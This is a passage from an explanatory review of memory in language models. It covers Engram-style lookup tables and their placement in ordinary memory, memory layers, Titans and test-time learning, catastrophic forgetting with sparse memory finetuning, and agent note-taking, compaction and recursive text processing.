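Two other companies have tested how to divide parameters between experts and tables. Meituan's LongCat team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*) trained models with 280 million to 1.3 billion active parameters. They used a simpler design that adds the fetched vectors to the model's input. Their results broadly agree with the U-shaped curve. When a model had few experts, adding experts helped more than adding a table. Once it had many experts, a table was the better use of extra parameters, up to about half of the total. Tables were useful over a larger range in models with wider layers, which is encouraging for large models, but the benefit shrank as the number of layers grew.

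Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) reported less favorable results in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. They also kept total parameters fixed and gave the table 0, 10, 25 or 50% of them. Loss was lowest at 25%, close to the best share in the Engram paper. But it fell only from 1.202 to 1.197, and benchmark scores were not clearly better than with experts alone. BBH went from 65.7 to 65.5, and a multilingual version of MMLU fell by 2 points.

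The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. The Qwen team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, while Cheng and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter models on about 70. A table may help most early in training, before the experts have learned the common phrases, though neither team tested this. The Qwen models also use a different mix of attention layers. The estimate of the best share of parameters is well supported, but the gain in reasoning is not.

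The Qwen team got better results when they kept the experts unchanged and added a table. With a table of 12.5 million rows, loss fell from 1.585 to 1.541, and the average of nine benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 47.9. The extra parameters add almost no FLOP, so ability per unit of computation increases, though the model needs more memory. Larger tables lowered loss further but brought no further gains on most benchmarks. With four times as many rows, the mathematics score fell from 37.3 to 35.3, while scores on Chinese exams continued to rise.

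Another reason for caution is that Cheng and colleagues used the same training settings for every model in their allocation experiment, which may have inflated their gain. In a small study, *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, the independent researcher Kocur (2026) added a related kind of table, Chorus, to dense models with 16 to 349 million parameters and trained them on old Polish texts. When Kocur searched for the best learning rate separately for models with and without the table, the table's advantage shrank by 34–54%.

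With tuned learning rates and a table about as large as the model, Kocur's smallest model matched an ordinary one 1.34 times its size, but the largest matched one only 1.16 times its size. The models with tables trained only 3–11% faster than ordinary models with the same loss. Very large tables were a poor substitute for computation. A 47-million-parameter model with about a billion parameters in its table still had a higher loss than an ordinary model with 107 million. These models are tiny and dense, so the figures don't transfer directly to large mixtures of experts, but they show that a gain from lookup can shrink with scale.

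### Keeping the table in ordinary memory

A mixture of experts needs its experts on the AI chips or very close to them, because the router doesn't choose among them until a token reaches the layer. The addresses of the rows in Engram's table depend only on the tokens, so the software can compute them before the model starts on a token and fetch the rows while the chip works on the first layer. The table can then sit in the server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper and more plentiful than the memory on the chips.

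Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters and two dense models. The 4-billion-parameter model slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and the 8-billion-parameter model slowed by 2.8%. All fetches came from ordinary memory, so caching common phrases on the chip would probably reduce the delay. The test measured only speed, so it does not show that a table of that size would make these models better.

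Later work on released models confirms that the tables are easy to move off the chips. *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* (2026) goes further and stores a Qwen model's table on disks. With four disks and a cache holding one million of the table's 320 million rows, the model generated text 2.4% more slowly in chats and 3.4% more slowly in agent tasks than with the table in ordinary memory.

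### Tables in released models

DeepSeek added Engram to its models with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. The model has 552 billion parameters in the main network and 196 billion in two tables (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The tables make up 26% of the total, close to the best share in the allocation experiment. They cover phrases of up to four tokens. DeepSeek dropped the step that mixes in earlier tokens because it helped too little to justify the complexity.

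According to LMSYS (2026), the tables take up 189 GiB (203 gigabytes), and operators can keep them on the chips or in ordinary memory. Chen and colleagues report that on a server with eight chips, keeping the tables on the chips leaves room for a KV cache only a ninth as large as when the tables are in ordinary memory.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters and another 51 billion in a single table. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Lite has more than 30 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in tables. Liu and colleagues report that it beat a model of the same size that had experts but no tables.

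Adoption is evidence that these companies find tables worthwhile, but not of how much the tables contribute. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has new attention layers and better training data, and its report compares it only with earlier models. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored 42.3 before the later stages of training, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash, which has fewer parameters. V4-Pro, which has no table but more than twice as many parameters as V4.1-Flash, scored 55.2, so on this test the table did not make up for the smaller model's size.

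### Memory layers and Memory Decoder

Engram's addresses come from the words themselves. An older approach, which Meta scaled up in *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), computes the address from the token's current vector. The layer compares that vector with a large set of keys, selects the best matches and adds up the values stored with them. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are parameters learned in training rather than vectors computed from the current text.

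The advantage is that the address can reflect the whole context. Two different descriptions of Diana could lead to the same entry if earlier layers have produced similar vectors for them. But the software can't fetch anything until the model reaches the layer, and searching the keys takes extra computation. Kocur cites Meta's result that models with memory layers outperformed dense models that used more than twice the computation. That is a substantial gain, but mixtures of experts also beat dense models by a wide margin.

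Memory Decoder sounds similar but uses a second transformer, trained to act as the memory. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) first build an index of 207 billion positions in a text collection. For each training context, they search the index for the most similar positions and count which tokens came next. The memory model learns to predict those counts as well as the actual next token, so it needs no search after training. In use, the main model and the memory model process the same text in parallel, and the system averages their predictions with a fixed weight.

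Pythia-410M's average score on 17 benchmarks rose from 29.9 to 37.3 when it was paired with a memory of 6.9 billion parameters. The pair matched Pythia-12B, which scored 37.2, with 39% fewer parameters. The pair and Pythia-12B each use all their parameters for every token, so by the 2N rule the pair also needs about 39% less compute at inference.

The training comparison is much less favorable. The memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B, already trained on 300 billion tokens, and was then trained on 300 billion more. By the 6ND rule, all this training took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP, excluding the work of building and searching the index, compared with 2.2 × 10²² for Pythia-12B. Most of the pair's ability may also come from the memory being a good language model by itself. A fairer test of the method would compare the pair with Pythia-6.9B after the same amount of extra training on ordinary text.

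Memory Decoder's clearest practical use is adding specialist knowledge to existing models. Wei and colleagues trained memories of 1.7 billion parameters for biology, law and finance. Adding them raised average scores by more than 9 points for Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without changing those models. A developer can spend the compute to train such a memory once and then use it with several models.

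### Limits of a fixed table

The largest experiment that compares Engram with an equally large model without a table used about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used roughly 700 times as much, and the largest models use even more. The best share for the table was the same at two compute budgets, but these differed only by a factor of three, so they provide little evidence about whether the gain of 1.09 would grow or disappear at the scale of these larger models.

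Engram also chooses which rows to look up from the nearby words alone. A question about "the first wife of Prince Charles" does not contain the phrase "Princess of Wales", so the model can't use the rows for that phrase unless it first writes out the title itself. Adding longer phrases doesn't easily fix this, because most of them are too rare for their rows to get much training. Cheng and colleagues found that including four-token phrases in a table of 1.6 billion parameters slightly increased the loss.

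Finally, the table stops changing when training ends. It can't record anything a user says, and its facts go out of date along with the rest of the model. Developers can correct individual entries afterward. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores a separate correction for each chosen phrase and adds it to the fetched vector whenever that exact phrase occurs, without affecting other phrases that share the same rows. But someone has to decide which facts to change and compute the corrections, because the model doesn't learn them from use.

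## Can a model keep learning while it is in use?

With test-time learning, some of a model's weights keep changing during use, unlike the lookup tables described above. Most published work applies this to a single long text. The changing weights replace a growing KV cache, and the software discards them when the text ends. Small models that do this can predict long texts as well as models with full attention, and process them faster, but they often fail to retrieve exact details. Learning that lasts across sessions is harder, because training a model on new facts tends to destroy old knowledge. Updating only a few weights at a time greatly reduces the damage, but the evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

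The two kinds of learning are easy to confuse, but the first does not carry over to a new conversation. If a user explained a company's filing system on Monday to an assistant with the first kind, the assistant could still use the explanation a million tokens later in the same conversation, but a new conversation on Tuesday would start from the original weights. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that knowledge acquired this way does not persist once the text is gone. *ATLAS* (2025), which proposes a similar memory, uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training" for the same reason.

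### How Titans stores what it reads

The best-known memory for a single text is Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed at Google Research. The memory is a small neural network, M, inside a larger model. As in attention, the model computes a key k and a value v for each token. The memory should return v when it receives k, and its loss is the squared error:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

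The gradient of this loss, ∇ℓ, shows how the weights of M would have to change to reduce the error. After each token, the software updates the weights in two steps:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise" because it is large when the memory's output is far from the actual value. The factor θ sets how strongly the current surprise changes the memory. The factor η sets how much of the previous change carries over, an effect known as momentum. Without momentum, the memory might store a surprising event but not the tokens just after it, which may matter as much but be less surprising. The forgetting gate α shrinks the old weights to make room for new information. The model computes all three factors from the current token, so it can learn to drop the momentum when the subject changes.

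Suppose the memory is a single number m, so that M(k) = mk and the gradient is 2k(mk − v). Let θ be 0.25, η be 0.5 and α be 0.1, and let m and S start at 0. The first token has a key of 1 and a value of 4. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 4) = −8, so S becomes 0.25 × 8 = 2, and m becomes 2. The second token has the same key and value. The error has halved, so the gradient is now −4. S becomes 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, half of it from momentum, and m becomes 0.9 × 2 + 2 = 3.8, so the memory now returns nearly the correct value of 4.

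Momentum can also push the memory away from a correct value. If the second value had been 2, which the memory already returned, the gradient would have been 0, but the leftover momentum would still have moved m to 2.8.

The model reads the memory by feeding a query into M and taking the output, without changing any weights. If M were a single matrix updated without momentum, the update would be almost the same as the gated delta rule in the hybrids above. A network with two or more layers can store more complicated relations between keys and values. Ordinary training sets everything else, including the matrices that produce the keys and values and the weights M starts each text with.

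Behrouz and colleagues tested three ways of joining the memory to attention, which covers only a limited stretch of text in each of them:

- Memory as context: The model divides the text into segments. Before it processes a segment, it queries the memory with that segment's tokens and places the retrieved vectors in front of them. Attention can then use these vectors or ignore them, and its output updates the memory.
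- Memory as gate: Attention and the memory process the same input side by side, and a gate mixes their outputs.
- Memory as layer: The memory processes the text first and passes its output to attention. Most earlier hybrids were built this way.

### The original results and an independent test

The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. The context and gate versions both averaged 52.5 on eight tests, mostly of common-sense reasoning, compared with 48.6 for a transformer and 51.4 for the best earlier hybrid. The layer version averaged 50.9 but trained fastest.

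The gains were larger on long texts. In one test, the models had to find an item hidden in 16,000 tokens of text, four times the length they had trained on. Without attention, the memory found it 81% of the time, while Mamba2 and DeltaNet, two other designs with a fixed-size memory, never found it. The context version found it 95% of the time. Each part of the update rule seemed to help. On another long-text test, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 87.1% without momentum and to 85.6% without the forgetting gate.

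The models had equal numbers of parameters and training tokens but not equal FLOP, and updating the memory takes extra computation. The memory also trained slightly slower than Mamba2, so these results don't establish a compute-equivalent gain. Behrouz and colleagues also reported that Titans beat GPT-4 at reasoning over facts scattered through very long documents, but the main comparison was between a small model fine-tuned for the benchmark and a general model that was not. *Nested Learning* notes that small models can do much worse on this benchmark without fine-tuning.

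Google did not release the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited* (2025). They had to guess several details, such as how many attention heads the model had and whether predictions should use all segments or only the last. They confirmed that the memory helps a model whose attention sees only short segments. Adding it raised a ranking score for predicting which film a user would watch next from 0.34 to 0.44, but an ordinary model not limited to segments scored 0.45. The full Titans model and an ordinary baseline were about equally good at filling in missing words in news articles.

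They could not reproduce the original accuracy in forecasting time series. Their error was 0.487, compared with 0.420 in the Google paper. The setup may explain part of this gap, because a rival model called iTransformer also did worse in their tests, with an error of 0.493 instead of 0.454. They used sequences of at most 512 tokens, so they did not test the claims about very long texts.

The last experiment by Di Nepi and colleagues comes closer to lasting learning. They froze the rest of a trained model and let only the memory keep learning from new articles for 50 passes. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen parts may have kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changed memory. If so, continued updates alone cannot turn a memory that works well within one text into a lasting one.

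### Adding a memory to an existing model

Training a new model for every memory design is expensive. Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, added Titans memories to the first four layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an existing model with about a billion parameters. They froze the original model and trained only 17 million new parameters. Attention over a whole text is a weighted average of two parts, attention to the current segment and attention to everything before it. Titan-Llama computes the first part exactly and replaces the second with a reading from the memory and a learned weight.

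| Model | QuALITY (questions on long stories and articles) | LongHealth (questions on patient records) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with full attention | 43.3 | 54.3 |
| First four layers limited to segments | 23.9 | 14.5 |
| Same, with memory | 40.5 | 40.8 |

The memory recovered most of the lost accuracy on both tests. The comparison probably overstates its benefit slightly, because Pan and Behrouz trained the new parameters partly on practice questions from QuALITY, while the version without memory had no new parameters to train. The model was less accurate than the original, but it generated text up to 37% faster at medium lengths and used 24% less computer memory while generating. In some configurations, though, its peak memory use while reading the prompt was higher than the original's.

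Much of the recovery depended on the other layers, which kept full attention. When Pan and Behrouz limited those layers to local windows too, only the memory could carry information between segments. Accuracy with memory then fell to 35.2 on QuALITY and 32.3 on LongHealth, and the model could no longer reliably find specific facts. This fits the evidence from hybrids that a fixed-size memory works best alongside some full attention.

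### Training on the text itself

A memory that reproduces keys and values doesn't necessarily help a model predict text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a model that keeps training during use on its ordinary task, predicting the next token. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, predicting each one from those before it. It then takes one gradient step to reduce its prediction errors and continues with the changed weights. Attention covers only the last 8,000 tokens, so any information from older text has to be stored in the weights.

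Only feed-forward networks in the last quarter of the layers change. Each of these layers also has a second feed-forward network that stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Applying this procedure to an ordinary model helps very little, because ordinary training optimizes the weights to predict well as they are, not to improve quickly. Tandon and colleagues instead used meta-learning, or learning to learn. They treated each training text as if the model were already in use, letting the weights change as the model read. They measured the loss along the way and adjusted the starting weights to lower it.

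Among designs with 3 billion parameters, each trained on 164 billion tokens, the new model had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and its advantage did not shrink as texts got longer. Hybrids based on Mamba2 and the gated delta rule fell behind full attention on the longest texts. At 128,000 tokens, the new model also processed its input 2.7 times as fast as full attention.

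Most of the advantage came from early tokens, and it was present even before the first gradient step. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, since updates will adapt them to the rest, whereas fixed weights have to suit the whole text.

The model was very bad at recalling details. It found a number hidden in 128,000 tokens 5% of the time, compared with 86% for full attention. Gradient steps evidently preserve what helps predict the text in general, such as its subject and style, but lose an isolated number. A low average loss can hide this failure because few tokens depend on such details.

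### Memories that change at different speeds

In a transformer, attention takes in every new token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. *Nested Learning*, also from Google, proposes filling the gap between these extremes with a chain of feed-forward networks that update at different intervals, for example one every 512 tokens and another every 2,000. If a faster-updating network overwrites something, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it.

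The resulting design, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also changes how it computes its own keys and values. A version of Hope with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 58.0 on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8 for Titans and 53.4 for a transformer. As with Titans, these comparisons did not control for the amount of computation (FLOPs) each model used.

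In a test more relevant to continued learning, researchers gave models material on two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other, and then asked for translations from both into English. A model with only its ordinary context window scored much lower than when it studied each language separately, and almost as low as with pretraining alone. With three extra levels of memory, the model nearly matched the ordinary model's scores from separate study. Both languages were part of one continuous input, so the test shows that the extra memory reduced forgetting within a session, but not that the learning would last for weeks.

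Forgetting also limits memories of the Titans type. In *Decision Titan*, Waide and Lieck (2026) added one to a model that had to repeat a series of instructions after a delay. The model handled delays 20 times as long as its attention window. They still consider forgetting the likely main limitation, and their model started each episode with a fresh memory.

### Why new learning destroys old knowledge

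Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skills when a neural network trains on new material. It happens because many tasks share the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. It answers one question with a + b, correctly giving 2, and another with a. If new training teaches it that the second answer is 3, a rises to 3 and the first answer becomes 4, which is wrong. The new loss does not include this error because the first question is not in the new training data.

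Pretraining largely avoids the problem by mixing all subjects together, so each adjustment is a compromise between them. Developers can do the same later by replaying old material alongside the new. This works, but the amount of material to replay grows as the model learns more. Another common method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The added weights still affect every token, so they can interfere with old knowledge.

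Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to change only weights that little else depends on. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model pretrained with a memory layer, the kind of lookup described in the previous section, in place of one feed-forward network. The layer has a million slots, and each token uses 32 of them in each of four heads.

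To learn a fact, the software counts how often the new text uses each slot and compares this with 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. A slot's score is its share of all uses in the new text multiplied by ln(1,001/(n + 1)), where n is the number of ordinary batches that use it. A slot with 0.5% of the uses that appears in 900 ordinary batches scores 0.005 × 0.105, or about 0.0005. A slot with only 0.2% of the uses that appears in 4 ordinary batches scores 0.002 × 5.3, or about 0.011, which is 20 times as high. The first slot probably handles something general, such as grammar, so changing it would be risky. The software updates only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

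Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, using several paraphrases of each. They then measured how much its score had fallen on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions:

| Method | Fall in score on old knowledge |
|---|---|
| Updating all weights | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. In a second experiment, with 1,824 Wikipedia passages, all three methods learned equally well, and the sparse method again forgot much less.

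Lin and colleagues chose the better optimizer for each method. The sparse method still forgot less when all of them used AdamW, so the difference in optimizers does not fully explain its advantage. Selecting the most-used slots, without the comparison to ordinary text, caused more forgetting.

Few existing models have memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) took a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced three of its feed-forward networks with memory layers. This damaged the model at first, so they had to train the new layers on general conversations before teaching it anything. Sparse updates then taught the model new facts with little forgetting, while updating all the weights made it worse at mathematics. A different formula for choosing slots reduced forgetting on one set of questions but slightly increased it on another.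 Both studies tested isolated facts, and it is unclear whether the method can teach a skill or how it behaves after millions of updates.

### Is lasting learning a missing ingredient?

Researchers disagree about how much this matters for building AI with general, human-level ability. *Nested Learning* compares current models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new lasting ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued in a 2025 essay that human workers are valuable largely because they improve on the job, and that written notes are a poor substitute. Patel compared relying on such notes to teaching the saxophone by dismissing each student after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

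Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a 2026 interview with Patel that the lack of lasting learning might not be a barrier, because models generalize from broad training and can learn a great deal from a long context window.

The second view already works in practice for facts. Even Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval, which finds stored text and puts it into the context window, is the natural solution today. The faster rise in capability scores since 2024 also came from models whose weights stay fixed after release, so that progress did not require lasting learning.

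The disagreement is about knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a feel for which of a company's customers need careful handling. The experiment with two languages suggests that a context window can be a poor place to accumulate skills, but it used small models. A better test would give a strong model months of work in one job and compare two approaches on the same compute budget: lasting updates to the model, and long context with good notes.

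### What learning in use costs

Every gradient step requires a backward pass, which takes about twice the compute of the forward pass. If a model updates only its last quarter of layers, as in the design by Tandon and colleagues, the backward pass covers only those layers and adds at most about 50% to the compute for reading a text. On long texts, the compute saved on attention can easily exceed this increase.

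Updates also fit poorly with parallel hardware. A chip can process thousands of tokens at once only if they all use the same weights, but each update changes the weights for the next group. Tandon and colleagues found that larger groups clearly raised the loss, while groups of fewer than 1,000 tokens used the hardware so inefficiently that experiments became difficult. Training is even harder, because meta-learning requires gradients of gradients, which the fastest attention software doesn't support. Their model took 3.4 times as long to train as a full-attention model on texts of 8,000 tokens, though it trained 1.2 times as fast on texts of 128,000. This is a serious drawback because most pretraining uses short texts. Tandon and colleagues suggest starting from an ordinary pretrained model, which would confine the slow training to a short final stage.

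Personal learning also requires separate weights for each user. In the version with 760 million parameters, 88 million change during use. A model ten times as large with the same share would have 880 million changing weights, or about 1.8 gigabytes per user at two bytes per weight. A million users would need 1.8 petabytes of storage. Speed is a bigger problem, because the chips must read each user's weights separately. At 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, reading the personal weights of 100 users takes about 59 milliseconds per token, while reading the entire model once for all of them takes 5 milliseconds. A long KV cache is also private to each user, so the extra reading is easier to justify when the weights replace a cache than when they are added to one.

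Sparse updates are much smaller. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, storing each fact changed 500 slots of 1,024 numbers, which take up about a megabyte. The training step processed 64 sequences of 64 tokens. The backward pass only has to reach the memory layer, halfway down the network, so the step takes about 3N FLOP per token, or about 12,000N in total. Reading a 64-token note takes 128N. By this estimate, storing a fact in the weights saves compute only if the model would otherwise have read the note about 100 times. Including the compute for writing the paraphrases raises that number.

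## Do stored notes and records make an agent more capable?

An agent can also remember things without changing its weights, by writing notes to a file and reading them later. Notes about past attempts have raised success rates on web and software tasks by roughly 3 to 17 percentage points, in one case with only 4% more tokens. Systems that take notes on conversations have done less well. In the largest recent comparison, a plain search through the original transcript beat all eleven such systems on the best-known test.

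### Writing, storing, finding and reading

External memory works in a four-step cycle. Suppose a user tells an assistant that her sister Ana is allergic to peanuts. The assistant decides this is worth keeping and writes a note, and the software stores it. Months later, the user asks for a restaurant for a family dinner. The software has to find the note, even though the request mentions neither Ana nor peanuts, and put it into the context window. The model then has to use it.

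Each step can fail. The note may read "Ana: peanut allergy" and omit that Ana is family. It may sit in storage beside a newer note that contradicts it. The search may miss it because its wording differs too much from the query. The model may overlook it among many other notes. Models get less accurate as the context grows, even when it contains all the relevant information, and *Slipstream* (2026) cites measured declines of 14% to 85%.

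Early systems only retrieved existing text. In retrieval-augmented generation, introduced in 2020, the software splits documents into passages and converts each into a vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors. It converts the user's question the same way and puts the passages with the closest vectors in front of the prompt. MemGPT (2023) let the model manage its own storage by moving facts between the context window and a larger external store, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. Mem0 (2025) extracts short facts from conversations and searches them when it receives a question.

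*Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) examines where newer systems lose information. The researchers sampled facts from conversations and checked whether the stored notes still contained them. Memory-R2 kept 73% of the facts intact and MemoryOS kept 98%. Yet MemoryOS still answered fewer questions correctly than a plain search of the transcript, because it had trouble finding the facts it had stored. In the systems they inspected, notes often scattered the evidence for one answer, mixed it with unrelated material or reworded it so that it no longer resembled the question.

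### Remembering conversations

Developers mostly use two tests of conversational memory, *LongMemEval* (2024) and LoCoMo. *LongMemEval* covers five abilities: extracting facts, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. The standard version of *LongMemEval* has 500 questions, each with its own history of about 115,000 tokens, according to *Chain-of-Memory* (2026). LoCoMo has 1,986 questions about ten much shorter conversations.

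These histories fit into the context windows of current models, so a model can read them in full. Reading everything is the baseline to beat, because it requires no memory system and discards nothing. A memory system that scores lower is worth using only if it costs less to run.

*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) compared the two approaches, using GPT-5-mini to answer the questions in both. With the full history, the model scored 82.4% on LongMemEval and 92.9% on LoCoMo. With facts extracted by Mem0, it scored 49.0% and 57.7%. Mem0 had condensed histories of about 101,600 tokens to 2,900 on average. It used a small model, GPT-5-nano, to extract the facts, and a stronger one might have lost less.

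The notes cost $0.0435 per history to write and $0.0013 per question to use, while one reading of the full history cost $0.0293. Providers charge 90% less for text they have just processed, because they can reuse its KV cache. With this discount on rereading the history, the memory system became cheaper after about ten questions and was 26% cheaper after twenty. But it also gave about 40% fewer correct answers, so each correct answer still cost roughly a quarter more than with the full history. Writing the notes also took about 328,000 tokens per history, three times the length of the history itself. Newer systems need fewer tokens. *LeanMem* (2026), for example, reports using about 118,000 on the same test, roughly the length of the average history.

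He and colleagues added a second baseline, plain retrieval from the transcript. The table shows the percentage of LongMemEval questions that each of three models answered correctly. The last row is a rough ceiling because the researchers picked out the relevant passages themselves.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 58.6 | 68.4 | 84.0 |
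| Plain retrieval, two rounds | 72.2 | 81.4 | 90.0 |
| Best of eleven memory systems | 71.0 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Relevant passages only | 73.4 | 84.6 | 92.8 |

Retrieval beat the full history, presumably because the model had less irrelevant text to read. The memory systems did relatively better on MINT-Eval, where the model has to combine facts that are easy to confuse. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the best memory system scored 38.4, above plain retrieval at 34.5 but slightly below the full history at 39.7. Notes can evidently help when an answer has to be pieced together.

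Developers of individual systems report higher scores. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% on LongMemEval, compared with 94.9% for a rival system, Mastra, and 71.2% for Zep. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports 65.6% for its own system and 66.6% when the model reads the full history, both with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These figures come from different answering models and judges, so ranking them means little. The useful measure is the difference between a system's score and that of the same model reading the full history.

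One simple improvement is to keep the transcript and search it along with the notes. When He and colleagues added this to a system called SimpleMem, its LongMemEval score with Qwen3.6-27B rose from 73.6 to 82.8, slightly above the score for plain retrieval.

Even a perfect score on LongMemEval would not show that an agent gets better at its work. *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that every answer in the benchmark is a fact someone explicitly stated in the conversation.

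### Condensing a long history

An agent on a long job fills its context window with its own actions and tool results. Compaction, also called context condensation, replaces most of this record with a summary. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, both do this periodically, according to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026).

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) describes a typical compaction procedure. When the record reaches a set length, the software prompts the model to write a handoff summary covering progress, key findings and possible next steps. The new context contains the original task, the summary and the last few steps in full. The agent continues from there, and the next compaction condenses the old summary along with everything since.

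Losses can therefore compound. If each summary kept 95% of the details that matter, about 60% would be left after ten rounds of summarizing. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), a summary that is too short also wastes computation, because the agent has to rediscover what it already knew.

Training a model to write better summaries is difficult because the agent succeeds or fails much later, after many other decisions. Jiang and colleagues use a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's behavior unchanged. Suppose the agent reopens a file after a compaction. If the model gives that action a probability of 90% with the full record but only 30% with the summary, the summary has probably lost something. The training software adds up these differences over all the tokens the agent writes before the next compaction.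 It rewards summaries that keep the total low and trains the agent to act more as it would with the full record.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 32,000-token context limit and up to three compactions per task. The baseline was the same model trained only on whether it completed the task. The new training signal raised the score by 4.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research across many documents, and by 4.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs. The agents also made fewer tool calls and used fewer tokens, and training took about as long as it did for the baseline. These results are for a very small model.

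*CompactionRL* (2026) also improved coding agents by training them with compaction, but the gains did not consistently carry over when the agents worked in a single context window. Such training may mainly teach a model to work with summaries.

A simpler alternative to summarizing is to delete old tool outputs and keep everything else. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Complexity Trap*, using five model configurations on SWE-bench Verified. Deletion halved the cost compared with keeping everything, and it solved as many problems as summarization, sometimes slightly more. Combining the two methods cut the cost by another 7% compared with deletion alone.

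Anthropic reports similar results for its own developer platform, which can automatically delete old tool results and give Claude a directory of files that last from one session to the next. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that deletion alone improved performance on an internal search test by 29%, and deletion plus the files by 39%, so most of the benefit came from removing text. In a separate web search test with 100 turns, deletion cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context. Anthropic does not give the underlying scores, so outsiders can't convert the percentages into a gain per unit of computation.

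### Examining a long text by program

Compaction is suitable only when the agent can do without some details. A Recursive Language Model keeps the entire text outside the model's context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) describe software that stores the text as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only its length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and pass pieces to other copies of itself or to a smaller model. It sees only a short excerpt of what the code prints, and the full results stay in variables.

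Suppose the text is a list of 5,000 questions and the user wants to know how many ask about a place. The main model can find out without reading the list itself, by writing code that sends 100 questions at a time to a smaller model for labeling and then counts the labels. A keyword search wouldn't work, because a question like "Where was Mozart born?" doesn't contain the word "place".

The researchers tested this with GPT-5 as the main model and GPT-5-mini for the calls. BrowseComp-Plus supplied 1,000 documents per question. In OOLONG, the answer depends on nearly every line of the text, and in OOLONG-Pairs it depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives the score and the average cost per task.

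| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the text directly | Too long | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Code only, no calls to a model | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Code and calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

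For document search, nearly all the benefit came from keeping the text outside the context window. An ordinary coding agent, OpenCode, scored even higher, at 94.0, when it had the documents in a file. The calls mattered on the other two tests, where the model had to interpret many separate lines.

The gain on OOLONG-Pairs is far too large to explain by spending alone. On OOLONG, however, the method scored 12 points higher than a direct reading but cost three times as much, and the researchers did not test how well GPT-5 would do with three attempts. The compaction baseline was also weak, because they used the much smaller GPT-5-nano to write its summaries to save money.

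Letting the called models make further calls has mixed effects. With GPT-5, three levels of calls raised the OOLONG-Pairs score to 76.0. With Qwen3-Coder, a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0, which the researchers blame on frequent syntax errors in that model's code. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of calls helped on complex tasks but hurt on simple retrieval. A second level lowered accuracy, and in one case execution time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

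### Extracting lessons from past attempts

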